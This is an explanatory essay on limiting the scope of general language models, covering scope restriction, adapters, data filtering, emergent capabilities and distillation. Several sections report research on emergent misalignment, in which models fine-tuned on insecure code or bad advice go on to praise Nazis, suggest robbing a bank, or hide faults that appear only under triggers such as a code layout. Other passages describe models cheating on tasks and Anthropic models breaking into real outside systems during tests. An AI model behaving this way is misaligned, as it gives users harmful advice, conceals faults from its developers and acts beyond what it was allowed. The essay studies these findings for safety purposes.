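Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, tested several ways of restricting a general model to a few tasks. In one experiment, they allowed a 7-billion-parameter model to do language tasks such as summarizing and judging the tone of reviews. They used mathematics and programming problems as examples of what to refuse, then tested the model on kinds of request from neither group.

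| Method | Refused mathematics and programming | Refused new kinds of off-task request | Wrongly refused its own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Circuit breaking | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Separate classifier | 100% | 91% | 19% |

Circuit breaking is training that disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests, so that the model can't answer them sensibly. The classifier is a small additional network that uses the main model's activations to allow or block its answer.

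Fine-tuning worked very well on the kinds of request it had covered, but worse than a plain instruction on other kinds. When Yunis and colleagues reversed the experiment and allowed only mathematics and programming, the fine-tuned model refused 52% of the new kinds of request, and the model given an instruction refused 28%. These are averages with a wide spread, and the model is small and old. Fine-tuning worked much better when the examples of what to refuse were more varied. But nobody has a full list of what a general model can do, so the examples can't cover everything it should refuse.

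Newer models follow instructions better, but they still have abilities beyond the assigned task. After Google moved its translation service to Gemini models in late 2025, The Decoder reported that people could get the service to answer a question instead of translating it. A determined person can often undo a limit set by a prompt or light fine-tuning.

### Adapters

Many companies fine-tune without touching the original weights. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits alongside the fixed ones. In the most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, a layer that used to compute *Wx* from its input *x* now computes

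$$Wx + BAx.$$

Training leaves *W*, the original grid of weights, unchanged and adjusts two thin grids, *A* and *B*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, *A* has 16 rows and *B* has 16 columns, so together they add 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. One copy of a large model can therefore serve many tasks, with a different adapter for each.

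For a while, iPhone apps could work almost literally as many services on one shared base model. Apple (2025) gave app developers direct access to the language model on its devices, and they could train adapters to specialize it. Each adapter worked with only one version of the model, so Apple told developers to train a new one for every version they wanted to support.

Apple has since withdrawn this option from outside developers. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked in 2026 for a toolkit to match the next operating system and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters as of version 27. The thread gives no reason, but having to retrain every adapter for every model update was probably unpopular. According to Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning*, apps can now switch models, tools and instructions during a session, and can use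 cloud models such as Claude and Gemini through the same framework. Apple still uses its own adapters for some image-editing features, such as Spatial Reframing in Photos, but outside developers have lost a way to change the model's weights for a task and have to rely more on instructions and tools.

An adapter can make a model much better at a task, but it leaves the original weights unchanged, so a company that removes the adapter has exactly the model it started with. Ordinary fine-tuning does change the original weights, but a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues found that it usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over the model's abilities, which gives the illusion that the abilities themselves have changed.

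A small adapter can have large effects. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters using adapters of rank 1, the lowest possible, on nine layers. This made the model misbehave on subjects unrelated to its fine-tuning.

### When a narrow fault spreads

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the answer didn't mention. The models then sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion parameters. The effect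 didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the user wanted insecure code for teaching.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers outside programming can also cause misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and then tried wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers during reinforcement learning could also cause misalignment.

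The same researchers compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found that several patterns had become stronger. The most important was one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. This fits the simulator reading quite well. A model trained to give harmful advice about brakes seems to become more likely to play the sort of character who would give it, which also affects its answers on other subjects.

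Newer models are still susceptible to emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models from four families, including a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, on insecure code, and alignment fell in all four. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that 17% to 35% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the field, while fine-tuning on good examples rarely produced any misaligned answers.

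Why doesn't the change stay narrow? *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn the narrow fault alone, but that the general version is more stable and more efficient, so training tends to end up there. Experts surveyed beforehand had failed to predict the effect. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere, according to their summary, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. In simplified form, training then minimizes

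$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda D,$$

where L<sub>task</sub> is the error on the medical examples, *D* measures how far the model's answers in other fields have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how much that movement costs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried changing the learning schedule instead. They found no strong run that learned the narrow task as well and stayed better aligned in general.

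The penalty is encouraging because a developer could use the same method to keep a useful change narrow. But someone has to decide which other behaviour to protect and collect examples of it.

### Faults that ordinary tests miss

Developers have simpler remedies that look very effective at first. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour in a model fine-tuned on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested whether such remedies remove the fault or only hide it.

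Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Both models looked almost normal on the usual test questions, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as code.

| Share of insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, misaligned answers in code layout | GPT-4.1, misaligned answers in code layout |
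|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 31% |
| 90% | 25% | 43% |

Without that instruction, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained in the code layout when only 5% of the examples were insecure, and also after further fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations. Even the teaching examples, which had seemed harmless in the original study, left GPT-4.1 with a similar hidden fault.

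Another of their datasets was a set of recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When these dishes made up a fifth of the recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. When the user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

These rates are rough. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* found that they shift substantially with the length of the test questions, and *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* found that the effect spreads more readily to questions that resemble the training examples. The experiments also use deliberately bad data, so a railway company that fine-tunes a model on two thousand correctly labelled complaints has little reason to expect emergent misalignment.

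Fine-tuning isn't a way to bound a model's motives. It can change how the model behaves on subjects that the company fine-tuning it never considered. If the company tests its translator on typical sentences, it could miss a fault that appears only with a certain kind of document.

### Leaving knowledge out of the base model

A developer can try not to teach a model an ability that would be hard to remove later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with the aim that they lack certain knowledge related to biological weapons. It used a public set of fairly harmless questions as a stand-in for the dangerous material.

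The filter had up to two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

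The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general knowledge and common sense. On biothreat questions that didn't list answer choices, they did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues compared data filtering with circuit breaking, which is applied to a finished model. As long as nobody changed the weights afterwards, the two methods worked about equally well, and neither did much harm to the model's other abilities. But the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore the knowledge, more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining. Circuit breaking could wear off even during fine-tuning for another purpose, which is a problem for any company that adapts a model after somebody else has made it safe.

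Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made the filter finer. A document about something else may contain one paragraph of medicine, and it is wasteful to discard the whole document. (GPT-2 is a good example of how much a model can learn from fragments. Its training documents were in English, but it picked up some basic French from the occasional quotation.) They took medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as a neighbouring one to keep. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and training then minimized the average of

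$$-\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

with m<sub>t</sub> set to 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Gato's developers used the same device to avoid training it to predict images. Here it means that the model can read a medical word in passing but gets no practice at producing one. In a stricter version, a blank marker also replaced the word itself.

With the stricter filtering, the largest models, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but were not noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which matters because the models in these studies are tiny by current standards.

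### What filtering can't bound

A filtered model can still use information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Drexler had asked developers to limit information in both training and use, and filtering limits it only in training. But a provider could also keep sensitive material in a separate database and connect it only for trusted users, so the same model would have the knowledge in one service and lack it in another.

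Filtering training data also seems to limit a model's competence in a chosen subject but do little to change its tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to prompt into toxic output. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can develop from almost anything.

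Filtering is also far from the competence limit that Drexler described, because it removes one subject and leaves the rest. He wanted a translator that couldn't plan a vehicle's path or do anything else far from translation. To make one by filtering, a developer would have to remove nearly every other skill while keeping the knowledge of sport, law and chemistry needed to translate well.

Commercial pressure also discourages developers from removing large parts of their training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied filters meant to remove low-quality text and found that, with enough computation, models did better when trained on the whole unfiltered pool. This suggests that developers with plenty of computation will be reluctant to discard much data. It doesn't show that removing one dangerous subject would make a model worse, because the filters had a different purpose.

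A developer who wants a narrow model could train one from scratch, but narrow training data may not be enough. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) found that, in an artificial task where some skills built on others, networks sometimes had to train on a wide range of problems to learn one narrow skill, because the easier problems prepared them for the harder ones. Extracting the skill from a general model was also difficult, because skills weren't confined to parts that the researchers could neatly remove. A developer could also distill the general model into a small one, or remove some of the experts from a mixture-of-experts model.

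### Software around the model

A company can reply that it doesn't matter whether the model can write recipes as long as the product never returns one, which ordinary software can often guarantee.

The guarantee is very strong for the railway company's complaint sorter, which can return only three labels. Its answer to each complaint can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 bits of information, or about 1.6, whatever happens inside the model. A fault of the kind that Dubiński and colleagues found could still make the sorter mislabel complaints, but it couldn't make it give a passenger dangerous medical advice.

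Translation is much harder to confine in this way. If a translation is 300 tokens long and the model chooses each from a vocabulary of 50,000, the output can carry up to 300 × log<sub>2</sub> 50,000 bits, or about 4,700. No simple rule about form will separate translations from everything else that fits in that space. The software could reject replies in the wrong language or of a suspicious length, and a second model could compare the reply's meaning with the original's, but that model will make mistakes too. In the language experiment by Yunis and colleagues, the separate classifier was the best method at catching unfamiliar requests, but it also turned away almost a fifth of the legitimate ones. In the mathematics experiment it turned away only 4% of legitimate requests, though circuit breaking caught slightly more of the unfamiliar ones.

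Software can replace a limit on competence when a task has a small set of permissible results. Translation, Drexler's favourite example of a bounded service, has a large one. A translator trained only on sentence pairs needed no guard because it had learned only to translate. A general model might answer a question instead of translating it, so it needs a guard that can distinguish a translation from an answer.

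## Capabilities discovered after training

Developers of general models train a model first and then find out what it can do. The development services in Drexler's forecast start with a chosen task, which determines what to test before training begins. Similarly, a railway company that trains its own complaint sorter can set aside some labelled complaints, count the sorter's mistakes on them and release it once there are few enough.

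Developers train a model first and test its capabilities afterward because pretraining has only one measure of success, the average penalty for predicting the next token badly. That average covers everything from recipes to tax law, so developers can't tell from its steady fall whether the model has learned to add four-digit numbers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that GPT-2 could translate, summarize and answer questions without being trained for any of these tasks.

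GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, was the first large case. Its developers found that they could give it a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, as the railway company might do with three sorted complaints. Researchers call this in-context learning. People could use it to give the model new tasks long after training had ended, so the abilities they discovered depended partly on what they thought to ask. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, wrote that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks language models can do this way.

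### Sudden abilities and how to score them

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Typically, models did no better than guessing until training reached a certain amount of computation, and then did much better. Bommasani and colleagues used the word more broadly, for abilities that arise without anyone designing them, including those that improve gradually.

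| Ability | First model to show it | Arithmetic operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting numbers of four or five digits | GPT-3, 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Doing better on mathematics word problems by reasoning in steps | LaMDA, 68 billion | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
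| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM, 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at comparing word meanings, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM later managed the task with the same general design and about eight times as much computation.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task takes *L* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the tester gives credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability

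$$p^L.$$

For a task of ten steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Steps right on average | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises gradually, while the last rises steeply. A tester who gave the weakest model a hundred problems would probably see no successes and conclude that it lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real steps aren't independent, but GPT-3's arithmetic fitted the pattern well. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps became smooth curves. Even the small models did better than chance under strict scoring once they were tested on many more problems.

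Schaeffer and his colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the jumps in performance that others had reported there involved one of two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the worry about unpredictable abilities could perhaps be set aside.

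Wei and colleagues had already found that the models' predictions were improving before their scores did. But they thought strict scoring only partly explained the jumps in scores, and they pointed out that it gave no way to predict the scale at which a jump would occur.

Strict scoring is often appropriate for safety. A model that gets nine out of ten steps right in an attack on a computer may achieve nothing, while a slightly better model may break in. Extrapolating from partial-credit scores would give some warning of this, but only if somebody had already thought of the attack, built a test for it and worked out how to score an incomplete attempt.

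### What later work found

A year later, a group including three of the same Stanford researchers found that better scoring doesn't always restore predictability (*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They studied multiple-choice tests, where a model's answer depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. As a model grows, the probability it gives to the right answer might rise from 0.2 to 0.3. But if the probability of a wrong answer rises from 0.1 to 0.4 at the same time, the model goes from right to wrong.

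On one science test, the model's raw probability for the right answer closely tracked training computation for about 90% of the questions. When the researchers compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the result closely tracked computation for only 40%. Switching to a score with partial credit made almost no difference.

Some jumps also appear in a model's probabilities, before any scoring. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models in five sizes, each trained ten times from different random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct next number stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between two saved versions of the model. The timing varied from run to run. Larger models learned the task earlier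 on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it.

The network's performance jumped when it learned which earlier tokens to attend to. One of its attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text, began attending to the previous token, and another began copying from the earlier sequence. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the later version's attention patterns into the version from just before the jump, that version could mostly do the task too.

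*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found something similar for addition. Separately trained models of the same size split into two groups, one that coped with longer sums and one that did badly on them. A developer that can afford only one full training run can't tell in advance which group its next model will fall into. But the models in both papers are tiny, and the tasks are simple enough to depend on a few attention patterns, so it isn't clear how often this happens in frontier models.

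Researchers have made some progress in forecasting new capabilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when a copying mechanism will appear in a particular training run from earlier signs inside the network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that predicts whether a model will later cheat on its tasks from measurements taken during training. Given one case in which the model later cheats and one in which it doesn't, the method ranks the first as more likely to involve cheating about 82% of the time. Both methods require someone to name the behaviour beforehand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains in capability are, and can't yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast.

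### Gains without further training

A model's abilities can also grow after its weights are final. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. The table of ten-step tasks suggests why the gain can be so large. If writing down each carried digit raises a model's reliability from 0.8 to 0.95 per step, its success rate on a ten-step sum rises from 11% to 60% without retraining.

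Tools can also improve a model's performance without retraining. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) starts its forecasts from scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Tools therefore removed nearly a fifth of the errors. Medprompt, a prompting method, also took GPT-4 past the best specialist model on medical exam questions without retraining.

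These gains are hard to anticipate from smaller models. Wei and colleagues reported that prompting for step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10<sup>23</sup> operations or more, and that fine-tuning on instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A developer who tried either method on a small model might have given up on it.

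### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attributed the capabilities to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working without supervision.

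A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous best model, Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs programs embedded in web pages. When testers asked it to turn these into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the newer model in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete, working attack the next morning.

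It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's software gave the model a program's source code and a short request to look for a vulnerability, then ran many copies at once. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. This kind of search reverses the arithmetic of the ten-step task, because only one attempt has to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

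$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing a task on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 1% in ten attempts and about 63% in a thousand. A tester with a small budget could easily miss an ability that a well-funded attacker would find.

Anthropic decided not to release the model generally and offered it to organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in that software first. Some people suspected that the model's abilities were exaggerated. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. These tests mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's advantage in finding them, because earlier models were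 already good at it and Anthropic's partners had suddenly started spending much more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from the model.

### How much of this was a surprise

"Did not explicitly train" is a narrower claim than it may sound. On its *Project Glasswing* page, Anthropic calls the model's strength in security "a direct result" of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. The company clearly wanted the model to be good at programming, and being able to repair a flaw involves knowing a good deal about how to exploit it.

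This also makes hacking an imperfect example of the dangers of generality. Drexler expected a system to lack only those abilities that were far from its task. Repairing software and attacking it are close together in his task space, so a specialist trained only to fix bugs would probably have picked up much of the same skill. But its developer would have had to look for unwelcome abilities around only one task, while the developer of a general model has to look around thousands.

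Surprises may also be getting smaller because developers now train for many abilities on purpose. GPT-3 learned arithmetic from text that nobody had chosen for teaching it. Today a developer that wants a model to handle insurance claims may build a practice environment for them, and is unlikely to be surprised when the model can handle them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes how recent reasoning models learned to work through long problems through large-scale reinforcement learning. When developers train for an ability deliberately, they are more often surprised by how good the model has become than by what kind of thing it can do.

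Mythos Preview fits this description fairly well. Anthropic already tested regularly for hacking ability. But an ability that arrives seven months early can still do harm if the people who patch software were counting on that time. An ability that depends on several others, as hacking did on programming, reasoning and persistence, may also arrive suddenly, even if each of them was trained on purpose and improved steadily.

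### Testing before release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, which left the company relying more on noisy trends and the impressions of its staff. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that no public test of writing exploits was hard enough when they first examined the model. Two harder tests appeared within weeks. On one, with 898 real flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times.

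Results also depend on which version of a model testers get and what software they run it with. Epoch AI traces part of the argument about Mythos Preview to an early version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. On the other new test, which has 41 flaws in a browser component, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. Only one other model gained full control in any, succeeding in two cases with a proprietary software setup and none with the standard one.

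Anthropic tries to allow for this in its tests for biological risks. It gives the model tools, tests several versions from different stages of training, including one without safeguards, and reports the highest score. Even so, Anthropic said it discovered oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do.

Some behaviour appears only after a test has ended. Anthropic held a new 24-hour review before letting its staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview, but *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company. Longer and more realistic tests carry their own risks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which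 Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests because a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

A test before release can prove that a general model has an ability, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that it doesn't, since a better prompt, a new tool or many more tries might change the result. Developers therefore have reason to release a model in stages and to test it again when people find better ways of using it. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with one model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the company's system card (2026), Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Such safeguards can cover only the dangerous abilities that somebody has already thought to look for.

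## Distilling general models into small task models

A company that needs a general model for only one task can train a much smaller model to copy its answers on that task, and so avoid paying for abilities it doesn't use. This process, called distillation, may still produce the separate specialists that Drexler forecast, though each would learn its task from a general model.

### How a student learns from a teacher

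Suppose the railway company's complaint sorter runs on a general model that works well but costs too much. For each complaint, the model computes a score for each label and turns the scores into probabilities. A passenger who wants money back for a late train might produce scores of 5 for "delays", 3 for "refunds" and 0 for "staff". The teacher's probabilities give the student more information than the label "delays" alone, because they also show that "refunds" was a reasonable second choice and "staff" wasn't.

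Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name. In their example, an image model is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Such small probabilities reveal how the teacher generalizes, yet they are so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided every score *z* by a temperature *T*:

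$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At a temperature of 1, the teacher gives the complaint an 88% probability of being about "delays", 12% for "refunds" and under 1% for "staff". At a temperature of 3, the probabilities are 59%, 30% and 11%, so the student can learn more from the second and third choices.

1. The company runs the teacher on many complaints and records its probabilities at a high temperature.
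2. It runs the student on the same complaints at the same temperature, and adjusts the student's weights to bring the two sets of probabilities closer.
3. Where it knows the true label, it also trains the student on that label at a temperature of 1.
4. It runs the finished student at a temperature of 1.

Steps 2 and 3 together minimize

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\bigl[-\log q_y(1)\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\, T^2 \Bigl[-\sum_i p_i(T)\log q_i(T)\Bigr].$$

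Here *p* is the teacher's probabilities, *q* is the student's, *y* is the true label, and λ sets how much the teacher counts. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results by giving the true labels much less weight than the teacher. A high temperature also shrinks the second term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about *T*², and multiplying the term by *T*² restores it.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) reports that a large network made 67 errors on a test of handwritten digits, while a smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large network's probabilities reduced its errors to 74.

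A company that rents a model usually sees only its text output, so it has to train the student on written answers. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the student more to learn from each answer by prompting the teacher for its reasoning too. For a question about carpeting a room, the reasoning includes the rule that area is length times width. The student learned to produce the label and the reasoning as two separate tasks, so it could give the label alone when deployed. On one benchmark, a student with 770 million parameters beat Google's PaLM, which was 700 times larger, after training on 80% of the available examples.

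Drexler cited this result in 2023 to support his view that specialization improves performance and lowers cost. The comparison favoured the students somewhat, since PaLM had only a few worked examples in its prompt. The students were small T5 models, which Google had pretrained on general text before they were specialized.

### When distillation saves computation

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when it is worth using a teacher at all. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will predict text. These students were small general models, so the results apply most directly to pretraining. The total computation is roughly

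$$3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)D_S + 3F(N_T)D_T,$$

where *F*(*N*) is the cost of running a model with *N* parameters on one token. The first term is the cost of training the student on *D<sub>S</sub>* tokens, the second is the cost of running the teacher on the same tokens, and the third is the cost of training the teacher on *D<sub>T</sub>* tokens. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, running it costs over three times as much as training the student.

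A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher should train the small model directly. Distillation is more efficient if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and if the training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, direct training does at least as well. Makers of general models meet the first condition because they have already trained the teacher and can use it for many students.

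Busbridge and colleagues found that as the teacher model improves, students eventually stop benefiting and then get worse, because they can no longer imitate it well. The newest frontier model may therefore be a poor teacher for a very small sorting model.

Distillation is now routine. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families among those whose developers train more efficient versions on a teacher model's answers, reasoning and records of agents at work. Developers also increasingly use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for every token. Distillation can produce narrow specialists, but most of these students are cheaper general models.

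### How many queries pay for a small model

Suppose it costs a company $50,000 to make a small model, including data and testing. A query costs $0.004 on the general model and $0.0004 on the small one, so each query saves $0.0036. The small model pays for itself after

$$\frac{50{,}000}{0.004-0.0004} \approx 13.9 \text{ million queries}.$$

If the general model gets cheaper and the small one doesn't, the number rises quickly.

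| General model's price per query | Saving per query | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| $0.004 | $0.0036 | 13.9 million |
| $0.002 | $0.0016 | 31.3 million |
| $0.001 | $0.0006 | 83.3 million |
| $0.0004 | none | it never pays |

At constant prices, a company with a million queries a month would recover its $50,000 in 14 months, but prices for a given level of performance have been falling at least threefold a year. If the general model's price falls steadily at that rate, the company's total savings peak at about $29,000 after two years, and it never breaks even. Even if the small model's running cost fell just as fast, the savings would never exceed about $39,000. With two million queries a month, the company would break even after about 13 months if only the general model's price fell, compared with seven at constant prices.

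Distillation therefore suits tasks that have a very high volume from the start. It also suits companies that need something a general model can't provide, such as answers on a phone with no internet connection.

### The case for small models in agents

Agents produce that kind of volume. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), researchers at NVIDIA argue that small models should handle most of the calls an agent makes. They call a model small if it runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025, most models under 10 billion parameters met that definition.

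An agent typically uses its model for a few narrow jobs, such as extracting a date or filling in the fields of a request to another program, and repeats them thousands of times. These jobs don't need a general model's other abilities, which can even cause errors because the surrounding software expects one exact format and a general model can produce many. The NVIDIA researchers estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters costs between a thirtieth and a tenth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

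The agent's own records can supply the training data. The researchers suggest that a company log the agent's calls, remove private information, group similar requests, and fine-tune a small model for each group, optionally using the general model as a teacher. They estimate that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough. The large model stays available for open conversation and difficult reasoning.

They also discuss three objections:

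- A large model may always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning can make the small one reliable enough, and that agents break work into steps too simple to need deep understanding.
- A general model may be cheaper to run because its provider can keep its machines busy with everyone's requests. The researchers accept that this depends on the case. In the example above, if the small model's machines were busy only a tenth of the time, each query would cost $0.004, the same as on the general model.
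- The industry has a head start with large models and has invested heavily in running them. They concede that this could decide the outcome, though they think the advantages of small models could overcome it.

The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends using small models by default and large ones as a fallback. Both papers make a stronger case that companies should do this than that they already do. The NVIDIA researchers estimate how many calls small models could take over in some open-source agents, not how many they handle now, and ask why new agents still rely on large general models. Almost all of the 30 prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025 relied on such models. Companies may have moved many routine calls to small models without announcing it, but nobody seems to have published a count.

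### Whether the student loses what nobody taught it

A small student model isn't necessarily limited to its task. Hinton and colleagues left every 3 out of the digit images they used for distillation. The student at first misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mainly because its tendency to answer "3" was far too low. After the researchers raised that tendency, it misread only 14. The student had not been trained on any images of 3s, but the teacher's probabilities indicated which 2s and 8s looked a little like one. Drexler wanted to limit a system by limiting the information it receives, but this student received information about 3s through the teacher's labels.

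The result is different if the teacher does not display the ability. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They also trained a model on English alone to serve as the teacher. They taught two students to match its outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The two students behaved almost identically, but when the researchers retrained both on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights took about as long as the English-only model.

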